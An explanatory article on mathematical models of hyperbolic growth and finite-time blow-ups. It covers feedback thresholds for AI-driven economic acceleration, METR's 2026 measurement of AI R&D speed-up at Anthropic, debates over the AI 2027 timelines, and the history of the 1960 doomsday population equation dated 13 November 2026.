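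If machines do the same share of the work everywhere, the economic loop matters too. General research adds f/3.1, or 0.32f, which alone would lower the threshold to 15.8%. But better technology also raises output, which leads to more capital, which raises output further. If α is a third before automation, this multiplies the 0.32f by 1.5, giving 0.48f. Machines that replace workers in producing goods add another f. The total is then about 7.5f, which puts the threshold at 13.4%, close to the paper's 13%.

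| Where machines do a share f of the work | Strength of the loops | Threshold by this arithmetic | Threshold in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 16.7% | 17% |
| Everywhere | about 7.5f | 13.4% | 13% |

The thresholds are low mainly because of the hardware figure, which accounts for two-thirds of the total even when machines work everywhere. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled about every 18 months, while its research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek point out that this implies a D of 0.2 only if chipmakers did not benefit from progress in other industries. If they did, their own research achieved less than it seems, and the true D is higher. With a D of 0.4, the threshold for hardware research alone would be 40%.

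The figure for software is uncertain too. Forethought lists estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, which is 1/D. They range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought puts the chance that feedback would make progress accelerate at about 50% through software alone, about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and about 90% if robots also build chip factories. These probabilities leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

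Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. They assume that machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Here the arithmetic above gives 1 for software, 0.25 for hardware and about 0.07 for the rest of the economy, for a total of 1.32. Software alone is at the threshold, so the small amount of automation elsewhere, mostly in hardware research, turns exponential growth into a blow-up. If D for software were 2, near the pessimistic end of the range Forethought considers reasonable, the total would be 0.82 and there would be no blow-up.

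The explosion condition, that the total is above 1, determines whether growth keeps accelerating. The six-year figure also depends on the initial growth rates and on how far the total exceeds 1, as in the one-variable equation. The condition does not determine how large output would become before something outside the model stopped the acceleration. It also treats the automated shares as fixed, although they would probably rise as AI improved.

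### Measurements of the loop

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to internal data and staff between August and October 2026. METR published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

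The estimate is based partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the change.

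METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, according to extracts from the assessment in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

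People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and less by doing research on its own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research.

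Measures of individual productivity give larger numbers. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa's models imply a much smaller increase in a researcher's total output, though it still more than doubles. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

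The METR assessment could err in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident about this. Outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

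A doubled pace of progress, even if measured precisely, would not show that the loop gain is above 1. If an AI tool doubles the research effort in a field and then never improves, progress is about twice as fast at first, but ideas become harder to find and the pace gradually returns to its old level. The field ends up permanently ahead of where it would have been, by a factor of 2 if D is 1 and by only 1.25 if D is 3.1. If the tool keeps improving, progress can stay faster than before even with a loop gain below 1, but it keeps accelerating only if the gain is above 1.

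In hyperbolic growth, whatever the value of ε, the growth rate doubles each time the time left until the blow-up halves, so each doubling of the rate takes half as long as the one before. If Anthropic's pace had followed this pattern and doubled over one year, it would double again in the next six months and again in the three months after that. METR's comparison of two periods gives only one ratio, which is not enough to identify this pattern.

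Data on the wider industry do not settle the question either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined four measures of AI capabilities from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines described those three best, one for models that reason step by step before answering and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved steadily, two to three times as fast as the earlier models. But several curves with continuing acceleration also fitted the individual measures well.

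## What an infinite result says about a model

A growth model with a loop gain above 1 reaches infinite output at a definite date. No real economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, so some part of such a model must be false. This argument is valid, but it proves less than people often suppose.

### The argument step by step

1. If the model describes output correctly at every date before t*, then output exceeds every finite value before t*.
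2. There is some value that real output will not exceed before t*.
3. Therefore, at some date before t*, the model describes output incorrectly.

The first premise is just the definition of a blow-up. The second is a modest claim about the world, since the bound can be any finite size and only has to hold until t*. Davidson (2021) supports it in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* by pointing out that finite resources cannot yield infinite output. This is clearest for physical goods. Nothing travels faster than light, so people can reach only a finite amount of matter in a given number of years.

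The premise is less obvious when output is measured in money and adjusted for quality, because nobody knows the maximum value of a better medicine or film. But growth models contain no theory of how such values could exceed every finite limit by a particular date.

The conclusion that the model fails before t* leaves open when it fails. Suppose t* is 2047. The feedback might have ended in the 19th century, or it might end once output has tripled or grown a millionfold. The conclusion is true in all three cases, but most of the predicted acceleration happens only in the last.

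A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to physical limits. Models of long-run growth assume that higher output leads to more people, but Davidson dates the end of this link in developed countries to around 1880, when output was far from any physical limit.

People have taken the infinity in such models as a literal forecast, a reason to reject the model, or the point where the model stops applying.

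### Forecasts that sound literal

Literal forecasts of infinity are hard to find, even among early writers on a technological singularity. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave one of the first models in which AI research reaches an "infinity point". It has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(log x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including artificial researchers, R is the rate of spending on AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both c and x start at 1. In the second equation, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years with human researchers alone, so A is about 0.17. A community twice as large would halve the doubling time to two years.

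Combining the equations eliminates x:

dc/dt = (A/2)·(c² − 1) + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, as in the growth equation with ε = 1, and c becomes infinite in finite time. Solomonoff measured time from the point when 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. If spending is $10 million a year, R is 0.1 and the infinity point comes about 11 years later.

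Solomonoff forecast that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years, not that it would reach infinity. According to the essay, infinities like this one usually indicate that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. The assumption Solomonoff considered critical was that computing costs would keep falling. Until then, their fall had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor.

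Forecasting that c will reach 100 relies on the equations for almost as long as forecasting that it will become infinite, though it sounds much more cautious. In the model, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By the time it reaches 100, a dollar must buy about 8,700 times as much computing power as at the start, an improvement that would take 52 years at the original pace. Solomonoff thought that technologies already on the horizon could sustain progress for several more orders of magnitude, so an improvement of this size might have been just within their range.

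*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) contains no equations. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily, and expected progress to then speed up beyond human control. Vinge called this a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In this account, people lose the ability to predict, but no quantity has to become infinite. So when Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting infinite output in finite time, they are offering an interpretation. Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen, for example if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed.

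### Infinity as a reason to reject a model

Solow argued against models that need exactly constant returns to capital, because even slightly increasing returns make output reach infinity in finite time. He thought returns were very unlikely to be exactly constant.

The infinity was only part of Solow's case against constant returns. He also judged that the evidence, if anything, went against them, and he would have reconsidered if data had strongly supported them. The infinity argument assumes that returns to capital follow the same formula forever. If they increase slightly for 50 years and diminish afterward, growth speeds up for a while and capital never becomes infinite.

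In many growth models, constant exponential growth requires some parameter to have exactly the right value. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that this is true of a wide class of models. Davidson instead takes this fragility as a reason to give more weight to the possibility that the steady growth of the past century or so is temporary, and that either slower or faster growth will follow.

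One objection to rejecting a model because it reaches infinity is that exponential growth can't continue forever either. At 2% a year, output grows by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 9,300 years. So every model with steady growth must also be false eventually, but economists use such models all the time.

Solow answers, in his joke about Christmas, that it matters how soon a model breaks the bounds. An exponential model eventually passes any bound, but this can happen arbitrarily late if the bound is large enough, so an economist can use the model for the next century without believing its results for the year 10,000. A model that blows up passes every bound before t*, however large the bound is.

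This answer is convincing when t* is near, but less so in Solow's own example, where capital starts out growing at 10% a year and becomes infinite after 200 years. If returns were exactly constant, capital would never become infinite, but it would keep growing at 10% a year and increase nearly 500-million-fold over the same 200 years, which is also unbelievable.

A practical disadvantage of models that blow up is that their predictions go from plausible to absurd very quickly. At a constant 3% a year, a quantity takes 384 years to grow from ten times its starting size to a million times. With ε = 1 and the same initial growth rate, it takes 3.3 years. Relying on such a model for a few years too long can therefore cause an enormous error, compared with a small one for an exponential model.

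### Growth with a speed limit

Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986) lets growth accelerate but rules out infinity by assumption. Companies in the model invest in research, and knowledge has increasing returns in the production of goods, which would normally make a blow-up possible. But Romer assumed that knowledge can never grow faster than some constant rate, α, however much companies spend on research. (This α is not capital's exponent in the production function.) The growth rate of output can therefore keep rising, but only toward a fixed upper limit.

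Romer needed the limit to keep a sum finite. In the model, the best plan for an economy is the one with the largest sum of people's well-being over all future time, with a discount that gives less weight to later years. If well-being grows at 3% a year, the sum is finite at a discount rate of 4% but infinite at 2%. When several plans all have infinite sums, comparing the sums can't identify the best one.

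In Romer's model, the sum is guaranteed to be finite if α·ρ < δ, where α is the maximum growth rate of knowledge, ρ measures how strongly knowledge raises output, and δ is the discount rate. If knowledge can grow by at most 2% a year and ρ is 1.5, output can eventually grow by at most 3% a year, so any discount rate above 3% keeps the sum finite. Romer also analyzed a two-period version, in which the sum can't become infinite, and left out the limit on knowledge growth there.

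Research plausibly has a maximum speed. In an example from Romer, a research program costing less than 1% of a country's output might produce usable fusion power in 20 years, but no amount of money would produce it by next year. The example doesn't show what the maximum speed is, or that it stays constant as technology improves. A limit of 3% a year and a limit of 300% a year would both prevent a blow-up, but with very different consequences.

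Romer did not think the data ruled out acceleration. He compared growth in output per hour worked in whichever country had the highest productivity at the time. Growth was slightly negative in the Netherlands from 1700 to 1785, 0.5% a year in the United Kingdom from 1785 to 1820, 1.4% there from 1820 to 1890, and 2.3% in the United States from 1890 to 1979.

According to Sornette and Cauwels, economists automatically discard models with a finite-time singularity because they expect a proper theory to have a solution at every date. That requirement is sensible for a model meant to cover all future time, as Romer's was, but less relevant to one meant to describe the next 20 years.

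### Davidson's reply

Davidson's report examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate, before 2100. Many of the models that allow growth this fast also predict infinite output, and critics argue that nobody should trust a model with such an absurd implication.

Davidson distinguishes two ways to interpret the model's infinite result. Either the model's account of accelerating growth is never realistic, or it is realistic only up to a point. Davidson prefers the second, partly because many good theories apply only within limits. Newtonian mechanics is accurate for objects that move much more slowly than light, and physicists kept it even though it fails at higher speeds.

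Davidson also explains why the feedback would eventually stop. Better technology lets people produce more from the same physical resources, but once they are using those resources as well as possible, reinvesting output can no longer raise future output much. That makes infinite output impossible, but it doesn't imply that the economy is already close to the limit.

Explosive growth doesn't require an infinity, because some models produce only a Type I explosion, in which output stays finite at every date. A fully automated economy could grow very fast even if its technology never improved. Suppose that each machine produces enough in a year to build two more machines, that people reinvest a fifth of this output, and that 5% of machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows by 35% a year for as long as there are materials to build them.

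This reply addresses the objection that an infinite result discredits the models, but it gives no positive reason to trust them for growth of up to 30% a year. Physicists have tested Newtonian mechanics thoroughly and know where it fails. Economists have much weaker evidence about growth models, as Davidson acknowledges, and no economy has grown by 30% a year for long enough to test them at that rate.

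Davidson sometimes counts an infinity against a model. In a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, research has increasing returns, but a constant stream of new companies spreads research more thinly and keeps growth steady. If a government banned new companies, output would become infinite in finite time. Davidson finds this implausible, because it would mean the freedom to start companies greatly reduces long-run welfare. Restricting the model to moderate levels of output doesn't fully answer this objection, because the objection concerns what would happen after a policy change today.

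### A false infinity with an accurate date

An equation can be wrong about an infinity and still be almost exactly right about when something important happens. The inviscid Burgers equation, a standard example in fluid dynamics, describes a fluid moving along a line:

∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity and x is position. Under this equation, each bit of fluid keeps its own velocity. "Inviscid" means the equation leaves out viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water.

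Suppose the fluid at one point is moving at 10 meters per second, the fluid 100 meters ahead is at rest, and velocity falls evenly between them. The faster fluid catches up with the slower fluid in front, so the whole drop in velocity takes place within 50 meters after 5 seconds and within 10 meters after 9 seconds. After 10 seconds the distance is zero, so the slope of the velocity curve is infinite.

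The steepness of this slope, m, follows dm/dt = m², which is the growth equation with ε = 1. The initial steepness is 0.1 per second, so the formula t* = 1/(ε·g0) also gives 10 seconds.

In a real fluid, a shock forms at about this time. A shock is a very thin layer where the velocity changes abruptly, like the one that causes a sonic boom. Viscosity keeps its thickness above zero, so the slope is never infinite. The velocity stays between 0 and 10 meters per second throughout. If viscosity stops the steepening when the layer is a millimeter thick, the equation is accurate until the last ten-thousandth of a second before the predicted infinite slope.

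Vinge used the same comparison, writing that the singularity moves closer "like the shock in a compressible flow". But the date in the Burgers example is accurate because the missing force hardly matters until the slope is extremely steep. A growth model's date is similarly accurate only if growth meets no important obstacle until the quantity is extremely large, and how large it must be depends on ε.

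The next table shows how long before t* a quantity would reach various ceilings if it started out growing at 3% a year and followed the growth equation exactly until then.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting value | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 265 years | 21 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 167 years | 2.1 years | 12 days |
| 1 million | 84 years | 24 days | 18 minutes |
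| 1 trillion | 21 years | 35 minutes | 1 millisecond |

With ε = 1, the blow-up date is a good estimate of when the quantity reaches its ceiling, even if nobody knows whether the ceiling is a thousand or a trillion. The estimate is poor for either ceiling when ε = 0.1. The table doesn't apply if obstacles gradually weaken the feedback long before the ceiling, because the quantity then reaches it much later or never.

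Physicists also know what happens after the shock forms. The smooth solution ends, but momentum is still conserved, which determines how fast the shock moves. In this example, it moves at 5 meters per second, the average of the velocities on either side. Growth models have no comparable law for calculating what follows a blow-up.

### Infinity as a sign of change

Sornette and Cauwels believe that the breakdown of a model with a finite-time singularity is the most useful information in it. When a climbing rope begins to fail, each fiber that snaps puts more load on the others, so they snap faster and faster. The equations end in a singularity, and the rope breaks. Sornette and Cauwels similarly look for asset prices growing faster than exponentially, and take the singularity as a sign that a crash or some other change will come shortly before it.

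Their main example is the American housing market. In June 2005, Sornette's group published a paper warning that the market would change radically by the middle of 2006. House prices peaked early in 2006 and then fell sharply. The forecast came in advance, but one success doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms. House prices are also a favorable case, because buyers who expect rising prices push prices up, and once they stop expecting this, they lose their reason to buy. In an economy where machines and ideas produce more machines and ideas, slower growth need not cause a crash.

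Roodman treats the infinity in the model of world output as a sign of instability. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who describe singularities as idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Kendiukhov also sees a practical advantage in defining a technological singularity as the date when machine intelligence becomes infinite. Researchers disagree about how to measure intelligence and what level would count as a singularity, but infinite intelligence would exceed any level they chose.

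As Kendiukhov acknowledges, intelligence will never really become infinite, so a forecaster who uses this definition still has to say which finite level matters and when AI will reach it.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) question whether the singularity is a feature of the real process. They study models in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones, as inventions do. When time moves in steps, the number of things is finite after every step. The singularity appears only when they replace the steps with continuous time, so they urge caution in using it for predictions.

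Under the equation dx/dt = x², if x starts at 1 and time is continuous, x reaches infinity at time 1. If x instead increases by x² once per unit of time, it always stays finite, but its growth is hardly more believable. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and reaches about 10 trillion on the sixth step.

The continuous-time model implicitly assumes that every increase in x begins to speed up growth immediately. If each round of feedback took at least a fixed time, such as the time needed to build a chip factory, only finitely many rounds could happen before t*.

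### Two kinds of regime change

"Regime change" can mean that a new mechanism takes over, in which case a model of the old mechanism doesn't describe growth under the new one. Once a drop falls from a tap, there is no longer a neck of water for surface tension and gravity to stretch. Similarly, the old link between output and population disappeared when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

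The term can also mean that the same law starts again with different parameters. Bettencourt, West and colleagues (2007) give the best-known example, a model of cities, in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. They found that a city's roads and cables increase less than in proportion to its population, while wages, patents and other measures of wealth and innovation increase more than in proportion. With a typical exponent of 1.15 for these measures of wealth and innovation, a city with twice the population produces about 2.2 times as much of them.

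They then assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining its current population and adding to it:

Y0·N^β = R·N + E·dN/dt

N is the population, Y0·N^β is the city's total resources, R is the yearly cost of maintaining one person, and E is the cost of adding one. Dividing by E gives the growth equation with depreciation, where ε = β − 1. If β is below 1, the population levels off. If β is above 1 and the city starts out growing, the population becomes infinite in finite time.

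Since no city can have infinitely many people, Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that growth must end in stagnation and collapse unless a major innovation comes first. Each innovation changes the constants in the equation and starts a new cycle of growth with a later blow-up date, and the city needs another innovation before then.

They also concluded that innovations have to come faster and faster. The time to blow-up is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the cycle. With β = 1.15, a city that starts a cycle with ten times the population has about 71% as much time before blow-up.

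The main difficulty is that the model has no rule for how an innovation affects the constants. If an innovation left them all unchanged, the new cycle would continue the old one and blow up on the same date. An innovation postpones the blow-up only if it makes a city of a given size grow more slowly, and the length of the next cycle depends on how much more slowly.

Suppose a city's population grows tenfold in each cycle and the first cycle lasts 50 years. If each innovation slows growth enough for every cycle to last 50 years, the city grows by an average of about 4.6% a year and never reaches infinity in finite time. If each cycle instead lasts about 71% as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into about 171 years. The innovations then only delay the infinity, and the city needs infinitely many of them within those 171 years.

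Bettencourt and colleagues estimated the exponents by comparing cities of different sizes, but the model requires exponents that describe how a single city changes as it grows. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2018) compared the two for traffic delays in American cities and found that, as individual cities grew, their delays did not follow the pattern seen across cities. If the same is true of wealth, an exponent of 1.15 across cities is not evidence that any city is heading for a blow-up.

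### An infinite task length

The number of people or machines can't be infinite, but some measures can become infinite without anything infinite existing. A car's miles per gallon rise without limit as its fuel use approaches zero, and an electric car gets infinitely many miles per gallon of gasoline because the calculation divides by zero.

A similar question arose about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its timelines forecast, by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others, used METR's measure of AI's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%.

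The forecast included several ways the horizon might grow. In one, each doubling took about 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.15. The doubling times then add up to ten times the first, so if the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), partly because the current horizon has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. If the horizon is one hour and the first doubling takes five months, it reaches 2,048 hours, about a working year, after 34 months. If the horizon is only 3.5 seconds, about a thousandth as long, with the same first doubling time, it reaches that level after 44 months, just ten months later. With a constant doubling time of five months, the difference would be 50 months. Titotal also argued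 that the curve fitted past data poorly and that the forecast included too little justification for it.

Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms but still thought the horizon could grow faster than exponentially. One reason is that an AI system's horizon is infinite by definition if it can complete tasks of every length at least as reliably as the measure requires. People can learn, correct their mistakes and keep working on a project for years, and an AI system with the same abilities might never reach a task length at which it fails too often.

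The AI Futures Model, which the same group published in December 2025, relates the horizon to computing power and better algorithms instead of directly to time. Each doubling can still require less progress than the last, so the horizon can become infinite.

The variable z = x^(−ε), which falls to zero as x becomes infinite, helps to separate harmless infinities from impossible ones. A car can use zero fuel per mile, but a population could reach z = 0 only with infinitely many people. For the time horizon, z = 0 would require only an AI system whose success rate stays above the chosen level however long the task is. The second premise of the argument from infinity, that the quantity has some bound before t*, might therefore be false for the time horizon.

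That would remove one objection to the curve, but it wouldn't support the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon could become infinite much earlier or later, or it could grow for decades and stay finite. Researchers also couldn't observe an infinite horizon directly, because they can test AI systems only on tasks of finite length. An infinite horizon wouldn't imply infinite output either, because the AI system would still need time, computing power and materials to do its work.

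## World population and the date of 13 November 2026

The best-known blow-up date, Friday 13 November 2026, has passed. An equation published in 1960 gave an infinite world population on that date. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion. Yet the equation had fitted centuries of data, and world population stayed close to it for three decades after publication.

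### The 1960 equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual model of animal populations, in which the growth rate falls as numbers rise, until the population levels off. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this model for creatures that can't communicate well, but argued that people can form coalitions. In game theory terms, a fully connected humanity is a single player whose opponent is nature, rather than many players competing with one another. More people could then mean better protection against hazards, better living conditions and faster growth.

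They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population, N:

growth rate = a·N^(1/k)

This is the growth equation with ε = 1/k. To find the constants, they searched reference works for estimates of world population, threw out any that seemed to copy another, and kept 24, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent, k, is 0.990 ± 0.009, so ε is about 1.01 and the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

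Two other numbers in the paper don't follow from these constants, though neither error affects the curve. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left until the blow-up, but its formula gives 0.503. The paper also gives a as 5.5×10^−12, but it should be about 4.3×10^−12.

The fraction 0.87 puts the blow-up in mid-November, but the paper's margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the data were not precise enough to identify a day. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025) calls the choice of day a joke in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

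### What the authors meant by the date

The paper's subtitle makes the infinity conditional on population growing as it had in the previous two millennia. Von Foerster and colleagues thought technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so lack of food would not stop this growth. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and they wanted people to keep the population from growing as it had.

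Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or slightly more than two children per family. One method they mentioned was taxing larger families heavily. Time magazine reported soon afterward that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to argue for population control.

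Parts of the paper are harder to read as a mere warning. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. That 4% is a share of calendar time, and the extrapolation spans infinitely many doublings of population.

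Other people soon cited the date as an ordinary forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern found it in genetics, ecology and demography textbooks from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually taken at face value (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026*, 2026). In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use pesticides.

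### Early objections

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to attack the paper, and some called it "ridiculous" or "manifestly absurd". Von Foerster and colleagues defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two batches of letters from 1961 and a further article by the three authors from April 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

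The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes an objection from a recent article in *Science* that population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but it rules out very little of the curve. The curve's doubling time is about half the time left until 13 November 2026, so it stays above nine months until 2025, when the equation gives about 120 billion people.

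Separating births from deaths gives a much tighter limit. The growth rate of world population is the birth rate minus the death rate. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. Even with no deaths, that birth rate would have limited growth to about 3.5% a year. The equation requires growth of 3.5% in 1998 and more after that, so women would have had to bear more and more children for population to stay on the curve.

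Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, makes a similar point in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Growth had sped up mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Once child mortality was low, reducing it further could add little to growth. Ediev thinks the biological limits of fertility would have ended hyperbolic growth in any case.

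In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn expected events to prove the forecast unreliable in record time, but world population took about 30 years to fall below the predicted curve.

### Population against the curve

The table compares the equation, evaluated at the start of each year, with rounded estimates of actual population. Figures are in billions.

| Year | Equation | Recorded population |
|---|---|---|
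| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

At first the equation underestimated the population. By 1975 there were about half a billion more people than it predicted, and in July of that year the mathematician James Serrin published a note in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?". By July 1987, according to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), the population had passed 5 billion, while the equation predicted 4.7 billion. Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" that September.

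The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the hyperbolic curve was consistently more accurate.

According to MacEachern, population fell behind the curve around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994. The difference hardly matters, because the two values were almost equal then. The equation gives 5.6 billion for the end of 1993, and Moffett (1994) put the actual population at about 5.6 billion in summer 1994. The gap then widened quickly, and in 2004 the curve passed 8.2 billion, the actual population in 2025.

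### The growth rate turned first

The growth rate began to decline 30 years before population fell behind the curve. It peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The equation gave only 1.6% for that year, so population pulled ahead of the curve in the 1960s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

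The Christian Science Monitor's *Not so many of us after all?* (1981) reported that the United Nations saw a "probably irreversible" decline in growth rates since the mid-1960s. But world population was still above the curve and stayed there for another decade. Moffett explains that poorer countries had unusually many young people, so births remained high even as families became smaller. The number of people added each year didn't peak until the late 1980s, at about 87 million.

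Checking whether the growth rate still rises with population is a quicker and more direct test of the equation than comparing totals, because that feedback produces the blow-up. The equation implies that a world of 8.2 billion people grows by 4.4% a year. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) puts recent growth at about 0.85%, down from 1.8% in the late 1980s. Since the 1960s, the growth rate has mostly fallen as population has risen, the opposite of the relationship in the equation.

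### Fewer births

Demographers call the underlying change the demographic transition. At first, birth and death rates are high, and population grows slowly. In the second stage, death rates fall while birth rates stay high, so growth speeds up. Later, birth rates fall too, and growth slows. Much of the acceleration that von Foerster and colleagues saw in the recent data came from the second stage, which could happen only once.

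The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. IBTimes UK lists better access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the growth of cities among the causes. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) adds that raising children costs more in cities, and that parents no longer needed to have as many children to be confident that some would reach adulthood. Falling child mortality therefore raised the growth rate at first and later helped lower it.

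Shortages of food or space don't explain the decline. Family size fell earliest in rich countries, where food was plentiful. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) predicts that living standards will keep rising even as population approaches a projected peak of 10.5 billion. Space was even further from running out. With the land area given in the 1960 paper, the equation doesn't reach one person per square meter until about eleven hours before it reaches infinity.

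The feedback weakened in the 1960s, when there were little more than 3 billion people, so knowing the earth's exact carrying capacity would not have corrected the forecast. If the feedback had lasted until population reached a ceiling, the blow-up date would have been a reasonable guide to when that happened, because ε is so close to 1. The curve passes 10 billion in 2008 and 100 billion in early 2025, so a tenfold error in the ceiling would have changed the date by only 17 years.

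The birth rate today is slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues called for. Population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and many people are still young. Ediev remarks that people evidently already had a built-in peoplo-stat. In surveys almost everywhere, people say they want about two children.

### When hyperbolic growth began and ended

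The original fit covered almost two thousand years, but the early part has not held up well. On the curve, population grows more than fivefold, from about 95 million at the time of Christ to 500 million in 1650. Discover's *Ten Myths of Population* starts from about 250 million, so population only doubled over the same period. Estimates for ancient times are rough, and the ones von Foerster and colleagues used must have been closer to the curve.

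The physicist Yakovenko repeated the exercise by plotting 1/N against time, using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. This plot is a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with ε = 1. The points lie on a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, and that line, extended, reaches zero in 2030.

Before 1700, growth was much slower. Yakovenko fits the period from 10,000 BCE with a growth rate that has two parts, one constant and one proportional to population. The constant part dominates while population is small, so growth is nearly exponential until about 3000 BCE, and then the rate gradually rises. This curve also blows up, but in the year 3130. Around 1693 the constants in the equation change, and the yearly increase in population becomes about four times as large. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

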